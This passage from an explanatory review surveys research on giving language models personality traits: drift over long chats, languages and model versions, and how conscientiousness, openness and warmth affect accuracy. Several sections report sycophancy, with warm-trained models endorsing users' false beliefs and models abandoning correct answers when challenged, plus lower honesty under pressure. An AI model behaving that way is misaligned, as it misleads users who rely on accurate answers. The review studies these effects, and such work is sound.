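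On the other hand, the table may understate the fading, because each rating covers the whole conversation up to that point. If the judges weighted all turns equally, turns 13 to 18 of the high persona would have scored about 11.4 on their own (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3). What happens after turn 18 is also unknown, and many real conversations run longer than that.

The low persona, which most resembles a careful worker, hardly changed. It was also close to how the models came across with no persona, so fading would have changed it little. A hospital assistant that is careful by default may therefore keep its manner better than an assistant for novelists whose prompt makes it eccentric.

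Self-reports can also change over the course of a conversation. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, play fictional characters and answer a questionnaire about their values, with and without a conversation beforehand. The researchers ranked the characters by their answers. The longer the conversation, the less the ranking matched the one produced without a conversation.

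A model can also drift away from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity linked to the "Assistant" character its developers trained. This direction resembles a persona vector, but it represents a whole character instead of a single trait. People can use certain prompts to push a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and some natural conversations move it away without anyone intending it.

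Developers who can read a model's activity could track its position along this axis from turn to turn, as they would with a persona vector. A large change would be a sign that the character was shifting, though the hospital wouldn't know from it whether the assistant had become less careful. The novelists' developers may want their assistant to be some distance from the default anyway.

Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) report in *Chameleon LLMs* that a user's persona influences how a chatbot's personality shifts during a conversation. Tests with a polite, neutral user may therefore miss how the chatbot's personality shifts with an impatient doctor.

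The hospital can avoid much of this drift by starting a new conversation for each order, since one patient's prescription rarely depends on another's. A novelist's assistant has to remember the plot, so its developers can't do the same. They could repeat the persona instructions at intervals, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest, and have people or judges rate late replies separately to see whether the repetition works.

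### Another language

RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026) describes *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a study in *Royal Society Open Science* by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China. The researchers gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat in English and Mandarin, and also tested Le Chat in French. They asked the models to answer as themselves and repeated each test 30 times.

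GPT-4o and Le Chat scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open in English than in Mandarin. In Mandarin, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as more conscientious and less neurotic, and DeepSeek-V3 scored as more open. Answers were consistent across repetitions in the same language, so these differences are drift, which more repetitions would not remove.

Developers can't correct for language with a simple rule, because the direction of the change depends on the model. National stereotypes don't help either. The researchers compared the models with people in the United States, China and France, and no model matched the profile of the country that produced it. The Chinese models were very unlike the Chinese population.

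*AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that models' average extraversion score was 8.2% higher in Russian than in English, while their optimism score was 6.4% lower in Japanese and 5.8% lower in German. The largest difference on any subscale was 20.2%, in Arabic, on a measure of how far self-worth depends on God's love.

Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, because a translated statement can be easier or harder to agree with than the original. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, now between languages. Translation can't explain all of it, though. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes a study in which the system's personality also changed between English speakers from different countries, following stereotypes of each country.

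Researchers disagree about what causes such effects. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) replies that uneven training data, the structure of the languages or how models split text into pieces could produce the same result without any cultural way of thinking. Developers have to deal with the change whatever its cause, but knowing the cause would help them predict whether it will appear in other tasks.

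The best evidence on deliberately set traits comes from Nagao and colleagues, who repeated their GPT-5.2 dialogues in Japanese. Language did not change the rated traits uniformly, but a few combinations of trait, role and style showed fairly large differences. These included an emotional chat partner with no assigned trait and a rational salesperson with high neuroticism, though the salesperson came across as emotionally unstable in both languages. An average over all the combinations would have hidden these differences.

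Changes in tone may be harmless. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports a study that found Claude wrote more politely and warmly in Arabic. The hospital can accept a warmer note, but it also needs to know whether the assistant still catches the dosing errors. To test that, its developers have to plant the same errors in orders in each language.

### A new version of the model

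Suppliers replace their models often, and a new one can have a different default character. The table gives each OpenAI model's average scores over 20 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.69 (0.17) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 (0.12) | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 (0.11) | 3.15 (0.28) | 3.10 (0.37) |
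| Agreeableness | 4.24 (0.13) | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 (0.20) | 1.98 (0.39) | 2.11 (0.21) |

Most scores barely changed, but extraversion fell by 0.63 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and conscientiousness rose by 0.57 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With 20 runs per model, random variation would typically produce a difference of less than 0.1, so these changes are systematic, though they are only changes in self-report.

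There is less evidence on what happens to a trait that a developer has set. Comparisons between models suggest that the same prompt can produce a trait at quite different strengths. In the workday descriptions, the judges gave the moderate persona an average score of 10.0 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.6 in GPT 5.1. The difference may be smaller between versions of a model than between models from different companies, but developers can't know without testing.

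A persona prompt at least still runs on a new model. A persona vector or a FATE-5 soft prompt is fitted to one model's internal activity, so developers have to rebuild it, and they also have to repeat any fine-tuning. Developers who run an open model on their own machines can keep the old version indefinitely, but those who rent access can keep it only until the supplier withdraws it.

### Single cases behind a good average

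Random variation averages out in a developer's statistics, but each patient's order usually gets only one run. *Stable Personas* gives a real example of an average hiding large deviations. When told to show few ADHD symptoms, the seven models averaged only 0.35 out of 36 on the judges' ratings, but GPT OSS 120B occasionally scored far higher. One of its descriptions reached 18, close to the high persona's average of 20.0.

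Suppose the hospital's developers give two versions of their assistant 100 orders to check, rate how thoroughly each version checks them on a scale from 0 to 100, and regard any rating below 60 as unsafe.

| Version | Ratings | Average | Unsafe checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 on all 100 orders | 85.0 | 0 |
| B | 94 on 95 orders, 20 on 5 orders | 90.3 | 5 |

Version B has the better average, but on a night with 2,000 orders it would give 100 of them almost no checking. If 1% of orders contain a serious error, about one of those 100 would have one. The hospital should choose version A.

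The developers' options for fixing version B depend on why it fails. If its lapses are random and independent, they can run every order twice and hold any order in which either run finds a problem. Both runs would lapse on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of orders, which is about 5 a night instead of 100.

If the lapses come from drift, the assistant will probably fail in the same way on a second run. Suppose 10 of the 100 test orders were in Spanish and all five lapses were among them. The assistant then failed on half of the Spanish orders, although its overall failure rate was 5%. The developers would find this out only by scoring each language separately.

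## What conscientiousness and openness do for the work they are chosen for

A trait can show in a model's behaviour and last all night without improving the work. Developers can tell whether setting the trait helps only by comparing the result with the model's default. Suppose the hospital's assistant catches 19 of 20 planted dosing errors with or without a prompt to be conscientious, but only 10 with a prompt to be careless. Comparing the two prompts would show a difference of nine errors, even though the conscientious prompt did not improve on the default. Many studies compare only high and low settings, so they can show that a trait affects the work but not that developers gain anything by setting it.

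### Conscientiousness raised and lowered

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did include the default in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They used the adjective prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues, always adding "extremely" to the adjectives, on GPT-4.1, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. These models are all much less capable than those of December 2026. They tested the models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) and ETHICS (moral judgement).

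Raising conscientiousness helped a little, but not in every model. On the part of ETHICS about duties, GPT-4.1 gained 3.5 percentage points and Llama 3 70B gained 6.9, while Llama 4 declined slightly. Lowering conscientiousness had a much larger effect, reducing all three models' scores by 20 to 40 points on the safety tests, which include tests of truthfulness and ethics. Their general knowledge scores also fell substantially.

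A gain of 3.5 points would be worth having in the hospital if it carried over from ethics questions to dosing errors, which nobody has shown. With 20 serious errors a night, it would mean catching about 0.7 more.

The size of the losses is less certain than their direction. Fitz and colleagues also varied the tone and word order of the prompts, among other things, and averaged the results.

| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
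|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| MMLU, correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| ETHICS (duties), correct | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| ETHICS (everyday morality), correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Admitted a mistake when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The differences in accuracy between the high and low prompts here are 4 to 15 points. If the low prompt alone lowers accuracy by 20 to 40 points, these differences should normally be at least that large. The biggest losses therefore probably depended on the exact wording of the prompt, or on which models and tests the researchers counted.

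The last row comes closest to the hospital's problem of an insistent doctor. The models first answered a factual question, and then the researchers told them they were wrong. Under the low prompt, 75.6% of the first answers were right, so the models had a mistake to admit on at most 24.4% of the questions. They admitted one on 76.1% of them, so they backed down from a correct answer on at least 51.7%. Under the high prompt, the same calculation gives at least 12.2%. The table has no figures for the default, so it doesn't show whether telling an assistant to be conscientious makes it firmer than giving it no such instruction.

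### A task that needs a critical judge

A search company can have a language model grade how well each result answers a query. This is more like checking orders than an exam is, because the model applies one standard to thousands of cases. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and DeepSeek-V3 grade about 15,500 pairs of queries and passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). Each model graded the pairs with no persona and with ten personas, one high and one low in each of the Big Five traits.

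They compared the grades with people's, using Cohen's kappa among other measures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and the human graders agree on 60% of passages and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The table gives some of the improvements the researchers highlight, so it leaves out the cases where a persona had no effect. "Steps" means the prompt included an instruction to break the problem into steps.

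| Model | Persona | Kappa by default | Kappa with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no steps | high conscientiousness | 0.306 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V3, steps | low agreeableness | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o mini, steps | low agreeableness | 0.246 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o mini, no steps | low agreeableness | 0.236 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3 8B, no steps | high neuroticism | 0.064 | 0.139 |

With high conscientiousness, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded better than the default on all three collections of passages. In Llama 3 8B, it made little difference or made the grades worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the reasoning ability to follow an instruction to be meticulous. Low agreeableness was the most dependable persona, with a higher kappa than the default in every model and collection.

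The wording of the personas may explain why. The conscientious persona plans its day to the minute and always includes "next steps or to-do items", which doesn't help with grading a passage. Grading mostly requires being sceptical and pointing out flaws, as the disagreeable persona does. The developers of a checking assistant might choose conscientiousness because it sounds right, even though the behaviour they need comes from disagreeableness.

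However, the hospital shouldn't simply copy the disagreeable persona. Chen and colleagues think that training on human feedback makes models too generous, and that this persona corrects the problem by making them stricter. People had marked 64% of the passages irrelevant, so a stricter grader had many inflated grades to correct. In the hospital, 99% of orders contain no serious error, so a stricter assistant may hold many more good orders.

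The models also rated their confidence in each grade from 0 to 100, and here low conscientiousness appeared to do best. It beat the default in all 24 comparisons on a score that combines two quantities:

A = 1 − average confidence when wrong

B = average confidence when right

combined score = 2AB / (A + B)

The score is flawed, so the result is not a good reason to prefer a careless assistant. Suppose a model's confidence is 95% when it is right and 75% when it is wrong. Then A is 0.25, B is 0.95 and the combined score is 0.40. A model that reports 50% every time scores 0.50, although its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Most of the models were overconfident, so a persona that lowered their confidence across the board could raise the score without making it more informative. The finding about high conscientiousness still matters, because the trait made several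 models more confident when they were right without lowering their confidence when they were wrong. A pharmacist should not take the confidence in a "conscientious" assistant's note as evidence that the note is correct.

### Exam results by field

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for a link between personality and competence without setting a trait directly. They further trained 11 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the same amount of text but a different mixture, such as court cases, classic novels or biomedical papers. They then tested the 11 new models and the original on two exams, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and on a personality inventory of about a thousand items.

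Wang and colleagues report that the best models were either very expressive or very restrained, and that restraint helps with complex reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, extraversion had a correlation of 0.43 with scores in science and mathematics and 0.48 with scores in social science. Neither is statistically significant, because a correlation across 12 models has to reach about 0.58 even when it is the only one tested. The threshold is higher when there are 70 correlations, as there are here across five traits, seven fields and two exams.

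Across all 12 models, conscientiousness had almost no correlation with the score on MMLU's health questions (about −0.05, calculated from the published figures). The most conscientious model, trained on medical papers and Wikipedia, got 62.1% of these questions right, compared with 69.8% for the original model.

The study is a weak test of conscientiousness. The models' scores for the trait ranged only from 2.93 to 3.46 on a five-point scale, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions, without which inventory scores are usually unreliable. Further training also mostly lowered exam scores, with the original model scoring best in 11 of the 14 combinations of field and exam. The differences between models may therefore reflect how much each mixture of text lowered performance rather than any difference in personality.

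### Openness and creativity tests

The novelists' developers want openness for the sake of originality. In *The Power of Personality*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave GLM-4-Flash all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits and set it four creativity tests, including one that asks for new uses for an everyday object. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 10 for originality and for elaboration (how detailed and developed the ideas are).

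Openness was correlated with both scores, as it is in people. But in each of the four tests, the combination of traits with the best results was high in neuroticism. In two of the tests it was high in all five traits, so high openness alone was not enough to identify it.

Neuroticism probably contributes less than this suggests. Averaged over all 32 combinations, it was associated with better scores in two tests and worse scores in the other two. The leading combinations also scored so close together that chance could easily have decided their order. In the test of naming things that fit a description, the top two scored 4.24 and 4.12 for originality, while single answers typically varied by about 1 point.

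Conscientiousness was associated with more elaboration in all four tests. It was also associated with more originality in three of them, but with less in the new-uses test, where Duan and colleagues think attention to detail may get in the way of free association.

The novelists' developers can't learn from the study whether to set openness, because its results include no model without a persona. The differences were also modest. Across the combinations, average originality in the new-uses test ranged from 6.12 to 6.80, and average accuracy on five knowledge and science exams ranged from 68.1% to 72.9%. Some of this variation may come from the wording of the trait statements. Those for high openness include "Am quick to understand things", and those for low openness include "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas". A model playing someone who struggles with ideas will probably do worse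 whether or not curiosity helps.

The tests also score each answer separately, so they can't detect an assistant that keeps offering the same plot twist.

### The same traits by steering

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many narrow features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose one feature for each trait and measured the model's accuracy with that feature added, with it subtracted, and without steering. The test was SocialEval, a set of questions about social situations, grouped by the ability they test.

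| Steered trait | Ability | Lowered | Default | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | creative skill | 60.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Openness | adaptability | 49.1% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Openness | persuasive skill | 45.7% | 45.7% | 51.9% |
| Openness | managing responsibilities | 63.8% | 57.1% | 50.9% |
| Openness | following rules | 57.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Conscientiousness | teamwork | 43.5% | 61.1% | 63.2% |
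| Conscientiousness | managing responsibilities | 44.6% | 57.1% | 61.8% |
| Conscientiousness | coping with stress | 47.2% | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Conscientiousness | ethical competence | 43.9% | 46.5% | 61.5% |

According to the appendix, raising openness brought "pronounced performance improvements", most notably in creative skill. But in the paper's figures, creative skill was the same with openness raised as it was by default. The claim in the main text is only that it was higher with openness raised than with openness lowered, which is true but may not mean much. The percentages fit a test of 30 questions, with 18 right answers when openness was lowered and 19 in the other two conditions, so the difference could come down to one question.

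The creative skill score changed more when the researchers steered other traits. It rose to 72.4% when they raised neuroticism and fell to 46.7% when they raised agreeableness. The first result resembles the wins for high neuroticism in the creativity tests, but on 30 questions chance alone typically shifts a score by about 9 points.

The openness result is not good evidence that openness is useless for creative work either, because the steering hardly changed openness. On the TRAIT test, where the model chooses between replies to a user's problem, it picked the more open reply 52.1% of the time by default and 54.4% when steered toward higher openness. With a persona prompt, the same model picked the more open reply 61.6% of the time, but Zhang, Wang and Su did not report SocialEval results for that prompt.

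Conscientiousness did better. All 11 abilities in the paper's table improved when the researchers raised it, though some by a tenth of a point. But the table lists only abilities chosen as characteristic of the trait. The paper also reports a substantial gain in managing details, the ability that matters most to the hospital, but gives no figure for it in the table.

### People working with agents of a set personality

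In many products a model works alongside a person, so its traits have to suit both the job and that person. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested this with 1,258 people in October 2024. Each person had 40 minutes to make display ads for a real think tank with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. A line in the agent's prompt randomly set it high or low in each of the Big Five traits. The teams produced 7,266 ads, which 1,168 other people rated.

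Conscientious agents lowered the quality of the text, and extraverted agents raised it. The researchers assigned the agents' traits at random, so the traits caused these differences. Open agents had no significant average effect, although a developer might choose openness for work like writing advertisements.

The effect of an agent's trait depended on the personality of the person working with it, so an average over all users would hide both harms and benefits. The worst pairing was an extraverted person with a conscientious agent, which lowered the ads' overall rating by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move an ad from the 50th percentile to about the 35th. Neurotic people also did worse with conscientious agents, by 0.26 standard deviations. Conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious or an open agent, and open people wrote better text with a conscientious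 one.

To find out what went wrong, Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat logs of the three worst pairings, two of which involved conscientious agents. In each, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. The prompt may have brought out the dutiful side of conscientiousness when the work needed deliberation. The same concern applies to the hospital's assistant if it defers to a senior doctor. The differences were small, though, and they depend on a model's labels.

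The researchers also ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Ads whose text had scored one standard deviation higher got 7.0% more clicks per view, which confirms that the ratings measured something of commercial value. The field test linked clicks to text quality, but only the earlier experiment linked quality to personality, so together they are only indirect evidence that an agent's personality changes clicks.

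This study also compares high and low levels of a trait. A conscientious agent did worse than an unconscientious one at writing ads, but either might be better or worse than an agent with no personality line.

### Why there may be more to lose than to gain

In studies that measured the default, lowering conscientiousness usually had a larger effect than raising it. The obvious explanation is that companies have already trained their models to be careful, so there is little room to raise the trait further. Zeng and colleagues found the same for agentic traits, which their models showed strongly without steering. Fitz and colleagues gave their models a personality inventory scored from 1 to 5, and the results fit this explanation.

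| Model | Conscientiousness: low prompt, default, high prompt | Openness: low prompt, default, high prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.10, 4.05, 5.00 | 1.10, 3.95, 4.93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.02, 3.88, 5.00 | 1.10, 3.75, 4.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28, 3.83, 4.88 | 1.40, 3.71, 4.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.05, 3.70, 5.00 | 1.10, 3.45, 4.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.27, 3.37, 4.80 | 1.71, 3.36, 4.17 |

GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score could rise by only 0.95 before it reached the top of the scale, but the prompt for low conscientiousness lowered it by 2.95. A prompt that asked the model to be neither careful nor careless also lowered the score, to 3.00. A developer who asks for "moderate" conscientiousness may therefore be asking for less than the model already has.

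Limited room to raise the trait score can't fully explain why raising the trait helped less than lowering it hurt. If GPT-4.1's test results had changed in proportion to its trait score, the 20 to 40 points it lost when the trait was lowered would imply a gain of about 6 to 13 when it was raised, but it gained 3.5 on the duties test. Llama 4's trait score had more room to rise than GPT-4.1's, yet its result fell slightly. In the steering study, the trait's score on TRAIT moved about equally far each way, from 87.0% up to 90.4% or down to 82.9%, yet eight of the 11 abilities lost more when the trait was lowered than they gained when it was raised.

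The tasks themselves are probably another reason. Telling a model to be lazy and negligent can easily make it miss questions it could have answered correctly, but telling it to be thorough only helps it avoid careless mistakes, since the instruction can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A good model may make few careless mistakes on short exam questions. It may make more late in a long working session, which none of these studies tested.

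The pattern also has exceptions. In the grading task, setting conscientiousness low generally gave poor results, but it gave strong results in DeepSeek-V3. In the steering study, raising conscientiousness increased ethical competence by 15 points, while lowering it reduced ethical competence by less than 3.

The steered model chose the open reply only about half the time by default, so it had much more room to increase in openness than in conscientiousness. The developers building for novelists may therefore gain more from setting openness than those building for the hospital would from setting conscientiousness. The evidence for this is thin, because the creativity tests didn't include the default model and the steering barely changed the model's openness.

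Prompting a model for a job that needs both conscientiousness and openness is even harder, because raising one trait can lower the other. The prompt that raised GPT-4.1's conscientiousness to the top of the scale also lowered its openness from 3.95 to 2.90.

### Whether trait words only make answers longer

When a trait prompt does help, the trait may not be the reason. A model told to be thorough may write more, and writing out intermediate steps often improves a model's answers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that their extraverted models' wordiness may have led them to reason at greater length.

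The grading study is the best test of this. In the version without steps, the prompt allowed the model to return only a single digit, so it couldn't reason in words. GPT-4o's kappa still rose from 0.306 to 0.325 with the conscientious persona, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.236 to 0.264 with the disagreeable one. Longer answers can't explain these gains, so the personas must have changed the judgement itself, perhaps by making the models stricter.

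Longer answers alone could still explain why conscientious personas scored well on elaboration, since that score rewards detail almost by definition. But length would not explain why the same personas were less original in the new-uses test.

Deliberation can also matter more than personality. Telling Llama 3 8B to work in steps raised its kappa by more than 0.1 under several personas, while the conscientious persona barely raised it. Developers who want a small model to think before it answers would do better to ask for that directly.

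None of these studies compared a trait description with a plain instruction to do the job carefully. The hospital's developers could make this comparison by running the same orders through a version prompted only to check each dose against the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function. If that version catches as many errors as the "conscientious" one, they don't need the trait.

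## What else changes when a trait is set

Setting a trait can have side effects even when the trait doesn't improve the model's work. Setting one Big Five trait often changes others, whether a developer uses a prompt or a steering vector. A loss of accuracy or honesty would matter more, because users often can't tell when an assistant has become less accurate, as they can when it has become friendlier. The best-studied case is warmth, which many companies want in their products.

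### Training five models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmer models get more answers wrong. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions and see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable.

The researchers selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies from ShareGPT, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer and instructed it not to change the facts. To check that the facts had not changed, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

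They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. All five are well behind the models of December 2026. To measure warmth, they used a small older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a reply would be after two kinds of opening:

warmth = log(probability after "My friend said" / probability after "The stranger said")

The real measure uses several openings of each kind. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer.

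The models answered four sets of questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common false beliefs | 500 | 8.4 |
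| Disinfo | conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin, while the warm one invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he escaped.

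### Sad users and mistaken users

The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question, for example to make the user sound sad or suggest a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the user adds | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
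|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 |
| how much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| any emotion | 8.9 |
| sadness | 11.9 |
| a false belief | 11.0 |
| a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and a feeling of closeness to the model made no significant difference when the researchers examined them separately.

According to the paper's abstract, warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but this range describes the worse conditions, not the average. In an earlier version, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warm training lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on plain questions by only 0.3 points, but lowered Qwen 32B's by 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief.

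Refusals may account for part of the difference. The researchers left them out of the results on every test except Disinfo. On medical questions, the original Llama 70B refused 633 times and the warm version only 50 times. The warm version therefore answered questions that the original had declined, some of which may have been hard. But GPT-4o refused medical questions about as often before and after training (40 and 35 times) and still became less accurate, so refusals can't explain the whole effect.

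### Checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other effects of warm training. It hardly changed scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or AdvBench (refusing harmful requests). The one clear exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

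The most informative check was training models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. If the conversations or the training process had caused the damage, cold training should have caused it too. The researchers also prompted some of the original models to be warm, without training them. The table shows accuracy (%) for two of the models, from the 2025 version of the paper.

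| Model | Version | Plain question | User states a false belief | Sad user states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | original | 78.5 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| | warm training | 73.7 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| | cold training | 85.4 | 77.7 | 76.1 |
| | warm prompt | 82.5 | 72.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | original | 82.7 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| | warm training | 73.0 | 65.7 | 49.3 |
| | cold training | 81.4 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
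| | warm prompt | 78.5 | 69.5 | 66.6 |

Cold training left Qwen almost unchanged and made Llama more accurate. The 2026 version adds a cold GPT-4o, which also performed about as well as the original model. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons.

Prompting a model to be warm generally did less harm than training it to be warm, and had less consistent effects. With Llama 70B, the prompt raised accuracy by about 4 points on plain questions but lowered it by about 4 points when a sad user stated a false belief. A developer who tested the prompt only on plain questions would have concluded that warmth made the model more accurate.

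### A reply that blames the training data

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main cause of these declines is distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it later faces. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, while the tests are mostly single factual questions. Training on the chats could therefore make a model worse at the tests whatever the tone of the replies.

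To check this, they built a larger ShareGPT training set of 15,870 conversations in three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's replies as they were. The second used the earlier study's instructions to make every reply warm. The third matched the tone to the request, so that replies were direct about facts and code, firm with a mistaken user, professional about medicine and safety, and warm when the user needed support.

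They also built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, such as exam questions in medicine and mathematics. This set had a warm version and a version with matched tone, but none with a neutral tone throughout.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on each version. The table shows the average change across the three models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, calculated from the published scores, and each model's score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In MASK, a model might be prompted to write an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The test compares the model's response with its answer when asked separately what it believes.

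| Training | Change on the three factual tests (points) | Llama honesty | Qwen3 honesty | DeepSeek honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT, tone unchanged | −6.3 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −5.9 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ShareGPT, matched tone | −5.8 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Test-like data, warm | −0.6 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Test-like data, matched tone | −1.9 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

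The factual scores support the reply. They fell by about 6 points after training on ShareGPT, whether or not the responses were warm, and barely fell after warm training on data resembling the test. Matching the tone to the request did not protect factual accuracy, but the matched version scored higher on honesty than the warm one in all three models and on both kinds of data.

### Where the reply falls short

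The honesty scores fit less well with the claim that warmth is not the root cause. On test-like data, which should have removed most of the mismatch, warm training lowered honesty in all three models. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, and Qwen3's fell from 0.31 to 0.22. With 125 prompts, chance alone typically shifts a difference like this by about 0.06, so Llama's fall is clearly real, but Qwen3's could be chance.

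The test-like data had no neutral version, so some of the fall could come from the data rather than the warmth. But the models trained with matched tone saw the same user prompts and stayed more honest, so the replies must have made a difference. Tone may not be the only reason, because the firm replies in the matched version also gave the models practice at contradicting a mistaken user.

The other difficulty is that if ShareGPT conversations damage a model whatever their tone, they should have damaged the cold-trained models too. The most likely explanation is that the two teams trained different models by different amounts. The earlier study trained cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues trained only 8B models, on about five times as many conversations (counting repeats) and at twice the learning rate the earlier study used for its open models. Small models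 may be easier to damage with any training. Llama 8B was the only model in the earlier study whose general knowledge clearly suffered, but the study did not train a cold version of it for comparison.

The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words. Ibrahim's warm models did well on multiple-choice MMLU even as their free answers got worse, so a multiple-choice test may miss the problem. Shi's main sycophancy test also had little room to show an increase in sycophancy, because Llama 8B already chose the user's opinion 96% of the time before Shi and colleagues trained it.

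The reply does cast doubt on how general the effect of sadness is. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. On TriviaQA, these sentences lowered the original Llama 8B's score by 4 points and the score of the version trained on test-like data to be warm by 5 points, so emotion hardly widened the gap. Honesty rose in every model they tested this way. However, the users in these questions did not suggest a wrong answer, and the earlier study found some of its largest losses when users did.

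The same team also trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward based mainly on how empathetic its replies were. Its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and its honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20. This was a single training run with no neutral version for comparison.

Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either title suggests. Training a model to change its tone can make it less accurate. In the larger models, warmth itself was probably the cause, because cold training on the same conversations did not have this effect. In small models, unsuitable training data can do as much harm as warmth. Training on data that resembles the model's intended use prevents most of the loss in factual accuracy, but it may not keep the model honest under pressure.

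A developer who trains a trait into a model should also train a second copy on the same conversations with the trait left out. If both copies get worse, the data or the training settings need fixing. If only the copy with the trait gets worse, the trait is the problem.

### Prompts that put accuracy first

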